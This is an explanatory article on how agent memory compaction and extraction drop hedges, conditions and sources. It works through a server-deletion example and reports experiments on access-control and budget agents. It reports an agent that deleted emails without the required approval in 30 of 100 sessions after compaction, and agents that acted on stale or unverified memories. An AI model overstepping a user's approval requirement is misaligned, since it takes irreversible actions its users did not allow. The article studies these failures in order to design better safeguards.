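# Memory formats and compaction designs that preserve conditions, provenance and uncertainty

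## What agent memory loses when history is rewritten

A language model agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each time the agent has to send it the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, the results of past actions and any standing instructions. This input is called the context. Engineers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the maximum a model can take in at once is its context window.

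When a long session outgrows the context window, the agent shortens its history, and the model then works from the shortened text. The words most at risk are often short qualifiers such as "may", "according to Priya" and "not until Friday". They limit a claim or an instruction, but the sentence still reads as complete without them. Researchers and engineers have proposed safeguards ranging from keeping the original turns to labelling each stored fact with its source. Most of the direct evidence on these safeguards dates from 2026 and comes from small or constructed experiments.

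### Why agents shorten their history

Some models now have very large context windows, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which accepts 1,000,000 tokens. Agents still fill them quickly. In a worked example from Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), a research agent read eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, and its context passed 335,000 tokens within five model calls. Agents have reason to shorten their context even when everything fits, because models recall details less accurately as it grows, an effect engineers call context rot. Anthropic's 2025 post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes attention as a budget that every new token partly uses up. The models' architecture relates each token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs.

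Compaction means replacing an agent's working context with a shorter version when it nears the limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) examines how current coding agents do it. OpenAI's Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed request for a summary, then replaces the history with that summary. Google's Gemini CLI does much the same. Anthropic's Claude Code first tries cuts that need less computation, such as trimming large tool outputs. Trimming does little harm where the agent can open the file again, but the agent can't recover a user's passing remark unless the designer has built a way to search old turns.

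Agents commonly keep the full transcript in storage, but they don't work from it because processing it for every question is expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues work through a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history, in which the agent would write a new 100,000-token summary for every question. At Fable 5's prices, each question would cost $8 for reading and $5 for writing, and the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Real compaction summaries are far shorter, so the writing figures are high, but the reading cost remains, less whatever caching saves. Deployed agents therefore carry the summary forward and build the next one from it, so a word dropped from the first summary stays missing unless someone says it again.

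### Memory writes and consolidation

A memory write turns part of an interaction into an entry kept for later steps or sessions. The agent might add a line to a notes file and read the file back the following week. In Anthropic's tools, compaction starts automatically at a token threshold and covers the whole transcript, whereas the model decides when to write a memory and what to put in it. The entry can remain after the conversation that explained it is gone. Consolidation merges such entries, such as two notes about the same server taken on different days. If the merge uses only the notes, it cannot restore a word that the original write left out.

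In all of these operations, a writer model produces the summary or entry and a reader model later acts on it, though the two are often the same model in separate calls. Tirmazi and colleagues formalize this. A "condenser" Cond turns the history X into a message of at most B tokens, and an "interpreter" Int must answer a later query q from that message alone, so the answer is Int(Cond(X), q). The condenser must finish the message before q arrives. They prove that, for a given error rate, the smallest workable B equals a known quantity in communication theory, the length of the shortest single message that a party holding the data can send so that another party, holding the question, can answer it.

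The writer model has to decide whether to keep a qualifier, such as that Priya only *thought* something, before the agent is about to act on the memory and it becomes clear whether the qualifier matters. Anthropic similarly warns engineers who build compaction systems that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance shows only later. Knowing the kind of question in advance may not help much. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context and told Anthropic's compaction service that later questions would only concern whether a given item was on the list. Answers from the compacted text were close to random guessing. A list of 15,000 items is much harder to compact than a handful of user remarks, so the result is weak evidence of how often a single remark would survive.

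### One note and a bad summary of it

Suppose that an agent is helping to move a company's files to a new server, and in the middle of the session the user writes:

> Priya thinks the March backup may be incomplete; don't delete the old server until she confirms.

Several hours of logs later, the agent compacts. A plausible bad summary would be:

> The March backup is incomplete. Next steps: re-run the backup, then delete the old server.

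The summary has the right topic, and its steps look sensible. At fifteen words, it is only one word shorter than the note. An agent working from the summary could re-run the backup, see the job finish without an error and delete the server without contacting Priya.

A qualifier is any wording that limits a claim or instruction by giving a condition, source, date or degree of certainty. "Until she confirms" is a condition, and the summary replaces it with one that the agent can meet by itself. The user's whole instruction about the server is a side constraint, which limits how the agent does the task and stays in force. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a side constraint can be recognized because removing it leaves the main goal of the task intact but makes different behaviour acceptable. A side constraint lapses when the user revises or revokes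 it, or when its scope runs out, which for this note means when Priya confirms.

Hedges are words that express uncertainty, such as "may" and, partly, "thinks". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to hedges when language models rewrite a text. In one of their examples, a radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase left out the hedge and attributed the space to the disease. A clinician relying on the paraphrase might begin treatment too early.

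The remaining loss is provenance, the record of where a stored item came from and how it has been rewritten. In the server note, the doubt is Priya's and reaches the agent second-hand, while the instruction comes from the user and Priya has the power to lift it. The summary leaves all of this out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to record agents' work, separates what influenced an action from what supports it, and points out that a false memory item can cause an action without supporting it. An agent that finds "the March backup is incomplete" in its context, with no name attached, cannot tell whether anyone checked.

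The losses also make each other worse. Without "may", a reader has no reason to ask anyone about the claim, and a reader who wants to ask anyway won't know to ask Priya, because her name is gone too.

### Why a summary loses the limits and keeps the goal

Part of the explanation is what developers ask the model to record. Anthropic's default compaction prompt, which He reproduces, gives continuity as the summary's purpose and invites the model to record "the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention limits on the task or who said what. The Pi prompt, which the open-source assistant OpenClaw uses, improves on this with a heading for constraints and preferences. It also requires exact file paths, function names and error messages, but it doesn't require the user's exact wording or provide a place for sources or degrees of certainty.

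A summary requested so that an agent can continue its work can serve that purpose without the qualifiers. A side constraint is by definition separate from the goal, so the agent can carry on without it, and nothing looks broken. The agent can also act on "the backup is incomplete" as easily as on "the backup may be incomplete", or more easily, because the definite version settles what to do.

The compression is also severe. In the compaction experiments of Wang and colleagues, open-weight models (whose parameters anyone may download) reduced histories of about 100,000 tokens to between roughly 350 and 860 tokens. Histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries nearly as long, so each remark in a longer session is less likely to be kept. The summary in He's research example was longer, at 2,783 tokens. As one would expect, it kept three facts central to the task and lost three figures from appendix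 tables. That was a single run, checked with six text searches for strings as short as "18", so it illustrates the effect but doesn't reliably measure its size.

Still, lack of room cannot fully explain the loss. The server note would take up about twenty tokens, which would fit even in a 350-token summary. Belem and colleagues found that models changed the expressed certainty of single sentences even when asked only to paraphrase them, and that most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Differences in length between the originals and the rewrites did not fully account for the effect. A larger token budget makes room for a hedge but does nothing else to make the writer model keep it.

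### From a tentative aim to a standing one

A wrong detail in a summary may cause a wrong answer, but a wrong goal can affect everything the agent does afterwards, because the model that reads the summary treats the listed goals and next steps as its assignment. If a user writes "we might retire the old server at some point, if the backup is sound", a summary with a heading for goals can easily turn that into "Goal: retire the old server", since the heading leaves no obvious place for the "might" and the "if". Once that line is in a memory file, it can reappear in sessions unrelated to servers.

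In a test, Wang and colleagues told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, compared with none before compaction. In the session they print, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam email rather than suggesting emails to delete.

Losing a condition can also make an agent too cautious. If its memory keeps "Don't delete the old server" but drops "until Priya confirms", the restriction becomes permanent. After Priya confirms in April, the agent keeps protecting a server that the company wants to switch off. So a safeguard has to preserve both the restriction and the event that ends it.

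### Two tests for a safeguard

Any proposed format or procedure has to pass two tests. The first is retention, measured as the share of cases in which the qualifier or constraint is still present after the writer model's rewrite. The second is compliance, measured as the share in which the reader model behaves as the constraint requires.

Wang and colleagues measured retention and compliance separately in their compaction experiments. For retention, they gave another model the constraint and the compacted text and asked it whether a reader could recover the constraint as a standing instruction. Paraphrases counted, but not vague resemblances. For compliance, they gave the reader model the compacted text and a new request, and it chose between two responses, only one of which respected the constraint. For the server note, the request might be "finish the clean-up", and the model would choose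 between deleting the server and asking whether Priya has confirmed.

Raw compliance can flatter a bad summary, since a model may choose the acceptable response by luck or ordinary caution. The reader in the main experiments, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, did so in about half of the cases without ever having seen the constraint. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate an "effective retention":

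ER = (C_compacted − C_none) / (C_appended − C_none)

C_compacted is compliance after ordinary compaction. C_none is compliance when the full history contains no constraint, and C_appended is compliance when the experimenters add the constraint directly after the summary. In one setting these were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%, which gives an ER of about 24%. About three quarters of the constraint's possible effect was therefore missing, even though compliance was 58.5%.

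A constraint can pass the retention test and still not be followed. When the constraint stood word for word at the start of an uncompacted history of about 100,000 tokens, the same reader model complied in only 59% to 71% of cases. When it came right after a short summary, the model complied in more than 93%. At least for this model, compliance depends strongly on where the constraint appears in the context.

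Both tests are harder to apply to hedges. For all 50 summaries, a human annotator and the judging model agreed on whether a constraint was present. But when Belem and colleagues showed people two texts and asked which expressed more certainty, the people's answers agreed only weakly (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Figures for how well hedges survive therefore rest on less reliable judgments than figures for constraints.

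### Four kinds of cost

Every safeguard also has a price, which comes in four forms:

- Stored tokens are everything that the safeguard keeps on disk or in a database. They are cheap, because no model reads them until the agent retrieves them.
- Tokens placed in the reader's context recur. The agent sends them again with every later call, and they use up window space and add to context rot.
- Extra model calls at writing come on top of the one call that a summary needs anyway. An example is a small model that checks each user message for constraints. In the setup of Wang and colleagues this took 0.03 seconds for a 100,000-token history with one user message, and up to 12.93 seconds for chat histories with about 257.
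- Extra calls or delay at reading arise when the agent must search a store, fetch an original turn or have a claim checked before it acts.

Keeping the server note's roughly 20 tokens in context for 200 more calls uses about 4,000 input tokens, which cost about four cents at Fable 5's price of $10 per million, before any caching discount. Keeping a thousand such notes for the same 200 calls would cost about $40 and take up about 20,000 tokens of the context window on each call.

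## Hedged wording, warning tags and second sources: what changes an agent's decision

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether hedges and sources change a reader model's decisions. In its experiments, an agent must make a decision based on a single remembered claim.

### A true remark that goes out of date

The most common version of the problem probably involves no deceit. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions early on that a colleague, Alice, has become an admin. Unrelated talk follows, and at some point Alice loses the role, leaving her with "viewer" clearance, the lowest level. Kwon then fed the conversations into two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to extract facts from a conversation and store them as standalone sentences. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the stored sentences and decided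 whether to grant access requests made in Alice's name.

When someone reported the change within the same conversation, both products recorded it and the agent granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. Each count comes from four invented conversations with four requests each, so the results show that the failure can happen but not how often.

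A perfect transcript would also have been out of date, since nobody had told the agent about the change. The products did remove the evidence that the claim began as somebody's passing remark. mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", without the speaker. LangMem stored that the promotion happened "last week", which becomes misleading once a week has passed. Kwon writes that the stored fact carries no trace of its age, which is too strong for mem0's sentence because it includes a date. The agent granted access despite that date.

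An agent may still use outdated information after the correction is stored. A typical store finds entries by similarity of meaning, so old and new statements about Alice's clearance match a question about it almost equally well. In *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark built on facts that change over time, the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. The reader model may also err when it has both versions. *STALE* (2026), which uses 400 scenarios about a user's changing circumstances, found that models could recognize a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the newer information.

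### The same claim in seven wordings

Kwon tested which part of a stored sentence changes the agent's decision by putting the claim directly into the agent's context, without using the memory products. The access-control agent compares a person's clearance with what a resource requires, on a scale of viewer, editor, admin and owner. It answers "grant", "deny" or, if it cannot reliably determine the clearance, "escalate". Alice's true clearance is viewer, but the memory records it as admin. A budget agent handles expense requests in the same way, using a remembered figure for the remaining budget that is too high. Because the true values are fixed in advance, a program can score every decision without a judging model.

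Five models played the agent: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B. All ran at temperature 0, which removes random variation from a model's output. Each rate is therefore exact for one hand-built list of requests, but comes with no estimate of how far off it might be for requests in general. The table shows the share of requests each agent wrongly granted, out of 72 per cell.

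| Wording of the remembered claim | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, credited to a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
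| Hedged, with "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% is a ceiling set by the mix of requests, because an agent that believes Alice is an admin grants whatever an admin may have and refuses only what requires an owner. Kwon concludes that agents respond to the confidence of the wording and ignore the source. The table mostly supports this for unhedged statements, since adding "a user states" lowered the rate substantially only for Haiku. It can't show whether an official-sounding source would raise the rate, because the statement without a source had already reached the ceiling.

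Hedged wording greatly reduced how often the models granted requests. The two Claude models granted almost no requests under any hedged wording, while the other three still granted some when the wording was "probably". All five stopped granting requests when the wording was "a user thinks". Naming who is unsure may help once a claim is tentative, but "thinks" is itself a hedge, so the two effects can't be separated in this test.

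To test whether a bias towards granting access was a simpler explanation of these results, Kwon reversed the error for three of the models, making Alice a real admin whom the memory described as a viewer. When the memory stated this flatly, all three refused every legitimate request. When it said "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama escalated, while GPT-4o mini still refused. The agents therefore followed flat wording both when it wrongly supported access and when it wrongly ruled it out.

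The budget agent reproduced the result for flat statements, with all five models wrongly approving 38% of requests whatever source the memory gave. Hedges did less than in the access task, which shows that a hedge that protects one kind of decision may do little for another. Sonnet, which had granted nothing on "probably" in the access task, wrongly approved 33% of expenses when the memory put the budget at "probably around" the inflated sum. GPT-4o mini stayed at 38% for "probably", "rumor has it" and "a user thinks". Only a statement that nobody had ever reconciled the figure worked on every model, cutting wrong approvals to 0–5%. Hedges were possibly weaker here because "probably around" a sum still gives the agent a number to compare with the expense, whereas "probably an admin" leaves it with a yes-or-no question it cannot answer. The experiments don't test this explanation.

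### Which hedges agents act on

Some hedges worked much better than others. Kwon sorted them into three groups of three phrasings and averaged the wrong grants in the access task:

- Modal words ("probably", "may", "might") left between 0% and 13%, depending on the model.
- Explicit statements that nobody had checked the claim left between 0% and 27%.
- Hearsay ("rumor has it", "someone said", "reportedly") left between 27% and 54%.

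Within the modal group, "probably" seems to account for nearly all the remaining grants. GPT-4o mini and Qwen had a 40% grant rate with "probably" in the earlier test, and an average of 13% across the three words leaves almost nothing for "may" and "might". Within the hearsay group, "reportedly" had the least effect. Its grant rate was 81% on four of the five models, the same as for the flat statement, and 68% on Llama.

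In a wider test of nine hearsay phrases on three models, no phrase led the models to discount a claim by a consistent amount. "I heard" brought wrong grants to 0% with Sonnet but left them at 85% with Llama, the ceiling for that set of requests. "Sources say" had no effect on any of the three. Each percentage comes from only 20 requests, so the exact values matter less than the disagreement between models. A retention score that only counts surviving hedge words can therefore mislead anyone testing a memory format. A summary that turns "Priya thinks the March backup may be incomplete" into "the March backup is reportedly incomplete" still contains a hedge, but the model that reads it may act as though it contained none.

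The agents' explanations for their decisions suggest that the marker fails in more than one way. In 19 grants based on "reportedly" wording, neither GPT-4o mini nor Llama mentioned the uncertainty. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 but still granted access. Kwon identified these mentions by keyword search, and a model's stated reasons may not match what produced its answer, but Sonnet's explanations show that a hedge can appear in an agent's stated reasoning without changing the decision.

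More capable models did better in the same test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 granted nothing on modal words and 5% on hearsay, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini granted 41% on hearsay. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested some newer models on a related question. The models read a short description of an everyday scene and estimated the probability that a statement about it was true. They then received one more piece of information, introduced either as "Here is something else you learned" or as "Someone said that", and estimated the probability again.

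With GPT-6.1 Sol, the plainly stated information moved the estimate by an average of 25.3 percentage points in the expected direction, and the hearsay version moved it by 5.4 points less. The reduction was 3.1 points out of 22.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 4.1 points for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at either of two reasoning settings. The hearsay wording ("someone said") therefore removed between about a seventh and a fifth of the effect. Jhang measured probabilities rather than actions, and nobody knows how large the discount should be for an everyday scene, so the result doesn't prove that these models trust hearsay too much. Still, given this result, it is unwise to assume that newer models will treat a hearsay marker as a reason to stop.

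### Warning tags and instructions to distrust

Developers who don't want to rewrite stored sentences can attach warnings to them. Kwon compared a passive warning with an active one. In the budget task, the passive warning was an "unverified" tag after the figure, with a note that the figure was recorded earlier, the ledger entries behind it were gone and nobody had reconciled it. The active warning was a statement that the figure was "known to be unreliable" and must not be trusted, with an instruction to escalate any decision that depended on it. The next table shows the access-control agent's results with equivalent warnings, both when the remembered clearance was wrong and when it was right.

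| Model | Wrong memory, no warning: wrongly granted | Wrong memory, tag: wrongly granted | Right memory, tag: needlessly escalated | Right memory, "do not trust": needlessly escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 100% |

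The tag substantially reduced wrong grants on the two Claude models but hardly changed them on the others. On the Claude models, it also made the agent escalate many requests that it could have decided correctly. GPT-4o mini made as many wrong grants as before and also escalated some requests needlessly.

The tag's effect on a given model also varied between tests. Sonnet responded to it best here, but when the false clearance came from mem0 with an "unverified" tag attached, Sonnet wrongly granted 52% of requests, the most of any model. Llama granted 28% in that test, compared with 71% in the table.

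Kwon attributes the tag's weakness to its position. The tag sits beside a sentence that still states the claim as certain, so a model can use the sentence and ignore the tag. With hedged wording, such as "the March backup may be incomplete", the doubt is part of the claim. A separate experiment, in which the agent had to add later amounts to a remembered subtotal, is consistent with this explanation. All five totals that followed were wrong with or without the tag, because a label doesn't change the arithmetic.

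But position can't be the whole explanation. In the seven-wordings test of the budget agent, a statement that the figure had never been reconciled brought GPT-4o mini's wrong approvals to 0%, but almost the same statement, used as a tag in the multi-step budget test, left them at 66%. The two tests also differed in their requests and surrounding text, so whether a model acts on the warning seems to depend on some combination of wording, position and task.

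*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found that models respond similarly unevenly to a source's stated reliability. Models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a wrong suggestion from a source that the prompt described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Google's Gemma followed the suggestion in 1.3% of cases when the stated figure was 20% and in 58.6% when it was 90%, while Qwen3-32B followed low-reliability and high-reliability sources at similar rates.

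Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how much a suggestion still influences a model after a plain warning. Two small models (about 2 billion parameters) still moved towards an answer that the prompt attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The average shift would raise an option's probability from 50% to about 61%. Explicit warnings about a retrieved passage also reduced its influence without removing it. Larger models may behave differently, and a multiple-choice hint is quite different from a clearance stored in memory.

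The "do not trust" instruction was far more dependable at preventing errors. It eliminated wrong grants on all five models and nearly eliminated wrong approvals in the budget task, where only Llama still made a few. But with a correct memory, all five models escalated every request, as the instruction told them to, because each decision depended only on the remembered value. No wording could have done much better, because an agent that sees only "clearance: admin" and a warning has the same information whether the memory is right or wrong. The warning can therefore reduce wrong grants only by adding needless escalations. That can be worthwhile before deleting a server, but not if it sends every routine request to a person.

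Agents also need a way to escalate. In an earlier paper, *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) gave agents memories that kept a wrong conclusion but dropped the information behind it, then required them to respond by calling a tool. When one of the tools let them escalate the case, the four leading commercial models took the harmful action at most 7% of the time. Without that tool, three of the four took the harmful action. The open-weight models and GPT-4o mini mostly took it even when they could escalate.

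### Checking against a second source

Agents made correct decisions again when they could check a second source. Kwon gave the access-control agent an identity directory that listed Alice as a viewer, while the memory still listed her as an admin. Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama, tested on 30 requests each, then made no wrongful grants and escalated no requests. They also granted legitimate requests when the memory and the directory agreed. A flat memory with no warning attached gave the same result, so the improvement came from the directory and not from an instruction to be suspicious.

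The conditions were favourable because the directory was designed to be correct, and the prompt described it as authoritative and included an instruction to check the memory against it. The experiment therefore did not test a directory that is out of date. An agent with a dependable directory also has little reason to remember clearances at all. Many remarks that agents store have no such record to check against. For the server note, the second source is Priya, and the agent would have to message her and wait for a reply.

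The directory result also qualifies the claim that agents ignore sources. A source label changed little when only one claim was available. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found almost no correlation (0.03 for GPT-4.1 mini) between a source's reliability and how far its claim moved a model's answer, and describing the claim as verified barely changed that. But the source can matter a good deal when two conflicting claims appear side by side. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory facts about fictional people and places. Most of the models preferred facts from government bodies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users.

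When Schuster and colleagues repeated the social media version, every model dropped its preference for the government source and switched to the repeated version, even if both copies came from the same account. The models kept preferring the government source when two accounts were listed above a single copy, so the switch came from the repeated text and not from the number of people who agreed. The models chose between two answers without any reasoning, which makes this an imperfect guide to agents. Still, if a memory has stored one remark about Alice three times, those entries might outweigh a single line in the directory, even though they all come from one source.

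Adding sources can also make a bad one harder to spot. All six models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) criticized a claim with flawed statistics when they saw it alone, but questioned it far less often when it appeared among four sources. Retrieving more material does not by itself provide a source known to be right, which is what helped in the directory experiment.

None of these measures protects against someone with write access to the memory who deliberately states a falsehood confidently. That is one reason not to base a consequential decision on a single remembered claim.

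### What the stores kept

Kwon also compared mem0 and LangMem with a store that saved each turn verbatim and retrieved it by similarity. Ten times, Kwon gave each store a casual remark that Alice had been promoted, followed by five access requests. Both products turned the remark into a standalone fact in every run, while the verbatim store never did.

This evidence mostly concerns whether the products keep provenance, not whether they keep uncertainty. The main test sentence, that Alice "was promoted to admin last week", contained no "may" or "probably", and the four alternative phrasings were just as definite. The score counted a remark as rewritten if the stored text no longer contained an attribution word such as "said" or "noted". The verbatim store could not fail this test because it puts "user:" in front of every turn.

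The agents' decisions are more informative. Without a warning, reading the original turn protected only Sonnet, which granted nothing wrongly. The other four models wrongly granted 72% of requests, exactly as they did with mem0's rewritten fact. An "unverified" tag changed this for three of them:

| Model | mem0 with tag | LangMem with tag | Verbatim store with tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 28% | 0% |
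| Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 34% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 54% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 48% | 72% |

For every model except Qwen, the tag worked much better beside the user's own words than beside a rewritten fact. Qwen showed the opposite pattern and granted everything an admin could have had. With 50 requests per cell, the differences are too large to ignore, but they come from variations on one scenario. They suggest that the original wording and a warning may need to be used together, at least with this generation of models.

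Kwon used real hedges in a smaller test of Zep, with twelve invented people. Zep is a hosted service that stores facts as dated links between people and things and tries to reconcile new information with old. When the input said that someone was "probably" an admin, Zep recorded no unqualified fact in any of the twelve cases. When the input was a rumour of a promotion, it recorded the promotion as a fact in eleven. When the input attributed the claim to a speaker, it dropped the speaker in all twelve.

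Losing "rumor has it" matters because four of the five agents had granted nothing on a claim worded that way. The hedge appears to be lost when a language model writes the memory entry. A simple classifier could still tell hedged from flat sentences in the embeddings that the mem0 setup used for search, and Kwon got better results by changing the extraction prompt to preserve hedges. Zep keeps the original turn alongside the fact it extracts, so an agent that fetched both could at least see that the promotion began as a rumour.

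## Keeping the original record beside the summary

An agent can recover a word that its summary left out if it can still read the user's original message. The simplest design writes no summary and lets the agent search the old turns. MemFit, a memory system from the University of Iowa, writes summaries but uses them mainly to find the original turns. Eywa and Agent Zero Memory answer mostly from extracted facts, each linked to the text it came from. All of these systems can keep "Priya thinks" and "until she confirms" on disk, but they differ in whether those words are in the model's input when it decides what to do with the old server.

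### Searching the original turns

*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) tests a typical verbatim store. A program labels each turn with its number and the session's date, then cuts the transcript into overlapping chunks of 512 characters. For each chunk it calculates an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. No language model rewrites the text. When a question arrives, the program looks for chunks that share words with it or have a similar embedding. A small model re-scores the best 30, and the top 15 go to the model that writes the answer.

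The server note is 96 characters long, so it would normally fit in one chunk. The question "Can I delete the old server?" shares three of its main words with the note, so the search would probably find the note. The model would then read the doubt, its source and the condition exactly as the user wrote them. If Priya has since confirmed, the search also has to find that message.

### Chunks against extracted facts

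To test whether extraction improves on this, An kept the search, the answering model (GPT-4o) and the judging model fixed and changed only what the store held. In the extraction version, GPT-4o mini read the conversation 40 turns at a time and wrote "artifacts", short records of eight types such as decision, reminder, key fact and event. Each artifact holds a statement, a verbatim quotation from the source message, the speaker's role, the turn number and a confidence score. In Kwon's tests, mem0 kept less than this and lost the information about who was speaking.

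The two main benchmarks consist of conversations that models generated and people checked. LoCoMo has ten two-person conversations of about 26,000 tokens each, and the main comparison uses 699 questions that require combining several turns, working out dates or adding background knowledge. LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 115,000 tokens. A third test uses 50 synthetic conversations, each with four planted facts that the agent is asked for after it has compressed its history.

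| What the store holds | Planted facts, exact match | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim chunks | 90.5% | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Extracted artifacts | 93.0% | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| Chunks and artifacts together | not tested | 42.5% | 64.6% |
| Running summary and last five turns | 14.0% | 5.7% | not tested |
| Last five turns only | 7.0% | 5.0% | 11.8% |
| Whole conversation in the prompt | not tested | 59.9% | 60.6% |

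The chunks beat the artifacts on both conversation benchmarks, by 15.9 points on LoCoMo and 22.0 on LongMemEval-S. On LongMemEval-S they also beat a model that read the whole history, although that model's score comes from the benchmark's creators, who used a different judge.

The planted-fact test comes closest to testing qualifiers. In one conversation the user asks the agent to "use type hints everywhere" (notes in code that state what kind of data a variable holds). The answer drawn from the summary was that the user prefers a consistent code style with type hints, which keeps the topic but loses "everywhere", just as the bad summary of the server note lost its condition. The summary scored only 19.0% even on word overlap, a looser measure than exact match, which can give a faithful paraphrase zero.

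The artifacts and chunks are practically level on planted facts, so the artifacts' top score there doesn't contradict the other two columns. The artifacts lead by five facts out of 200, but the two results come from runs about six months apart, and repeated runs of one configuration differed by 1 to 3.7 points. The artifacts also owe their score to the quotation inside each one, so this column compares two ways of keeping the user's words with a summary that doesn't keep them.

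In a harder version of the synthetic test, where each question combines two or three planted facts, extracted artifacts had a pass rate of 81.0%, compared with 25.0% for plain chunks. But the test suits extraction unusually well, because every planted fact is a single clear sentence of a type the extractor targets and becomes exactly one artifact. In longer conversations, people mention things in passing or spread them over several turns, and the extractor has to extract them before anyone has asked about them.

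Extraction can lose facts that the original conversation states outright. An examined the 58 LoCoMo questions that the agent answered correctly with the chunk store but incorrectly with the artifact store, and whose answer appears word for word in a single turn. In 17 of them, no artifact contained the answer. In another 23, the answer appeared only in a snippet of raw text that the extractor had copied as context. In the remaining 18, the extractor had recorded the fact, but the agent failed to retrieve or use it.

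The extractor sometimes missed negations and constraints ("does NOT want X") or turned them into their opposite. There is no count of these errors, so their frequency is unknown. In the server note, inverting "don't delete" would be worse than omitting it.

A weak extractor probably doesn't explain why artifacts scored lower than chunks. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o for the extraction left accuracy unchanged on a subset of 185 questions. With Anthropic's models in both roles, chunks scored 53.9% and artifacts 33.2%. The official mem0 package, tested on a wider set of 1,540 LoCoMo questions, scored 54.7%, compared with 69.9% for chunks. It trailed chunks most on questions about time (19.3% against 59.2%), because it rewrote or dropped dates that the chunks kept.

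Some of the gap arises because chunks are longer than artifacts and include neighbouring sentences, rather than because of wording. In An's test, splitting the verbatim text into sentence-sized pieces while giving the model the same number of tokens lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with a total gap of 16.3 points in that run. Most of the rest seems to come from information that extraction discards.

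Storing artifacts beside the chunks lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 2.8 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. So the damage comes from replacing the text, and designers can add structured records as long as the original stays searchable.

The chunk store has one clear weakness, which is that the model using it rarely declines questions it can't answer. LoCoMo includes 446 questions that the conversation doesn't answer, and the model declined only 6.5% of them when given chunks, compared with 15.0% when given artifacts. "Has Priya confirmed?" is this kind of question until she does. The search would return turns about Priya and the backup, and the model might wrongly answer yes based on them. Three attempts to make the model decline more often all reduced its accuracy on questions that did have an answer.

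Chunks also take more room, with the answering model reading an average of 2,127 tokens per question, compared with 1,191 for artifacts. The whole LoCoMo run cost $3.84 with chunks and $2.33 with artifacts. Because chunks produced more correct answers, the cost per thousand correct answers was nearly the same, at $12.50 for chunks and $11.90 for artifacts. With the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the answering model, the chunk run cost less than the artifact run ($0.23 compared with $0.27), because extraction costs the same whichever model answers.

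### Summaries that point to the turns

A search for "finish the clean-up" might miss the server note, which contains none of those words. MemFit, which Piehl and Ye (2026), in *MemFit*, developed for long conversations, tries to make such misses rarer. It works in these steps:

1. It stores every turn verbatim with its time and speaker, and adds it to a keyword index and an embedding index.
2. It divides the conversation where the topic changes, which it detects from falls in similarity between neighbouring turns. A language model then writes a two-sentence summary of each segment, and MemFit links the summary to the turns in that segment.
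3. When a question arrives, it collects the best matches from both indexes. The five best-matching summaries add all the turns they link to, and a second search uses rare words from the top results.
4. A small model re-scores everything against the question. The ten best items go to the reader model in date order, together with the turns just before and after each retrieved turn.

In the server example, a segment summary might mention moving files and cleaning up the old machine. The question about the clean-up would match that summary, and that match would bring in the note itself. The neighbouring turns help with replies such as "She says it's fine now", which names neither Priya nor the server.

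The summaries compete with the turns for the ten places, however, so they are not purely pointers. The prompt that produces them covers what the segment is about and "what is currently true of it", but has no instruction to keep doubts or sources. The reader could therefore receive "The March backup is incomplete" next to the user's more careful sentence, but would at least be able to compare the two.

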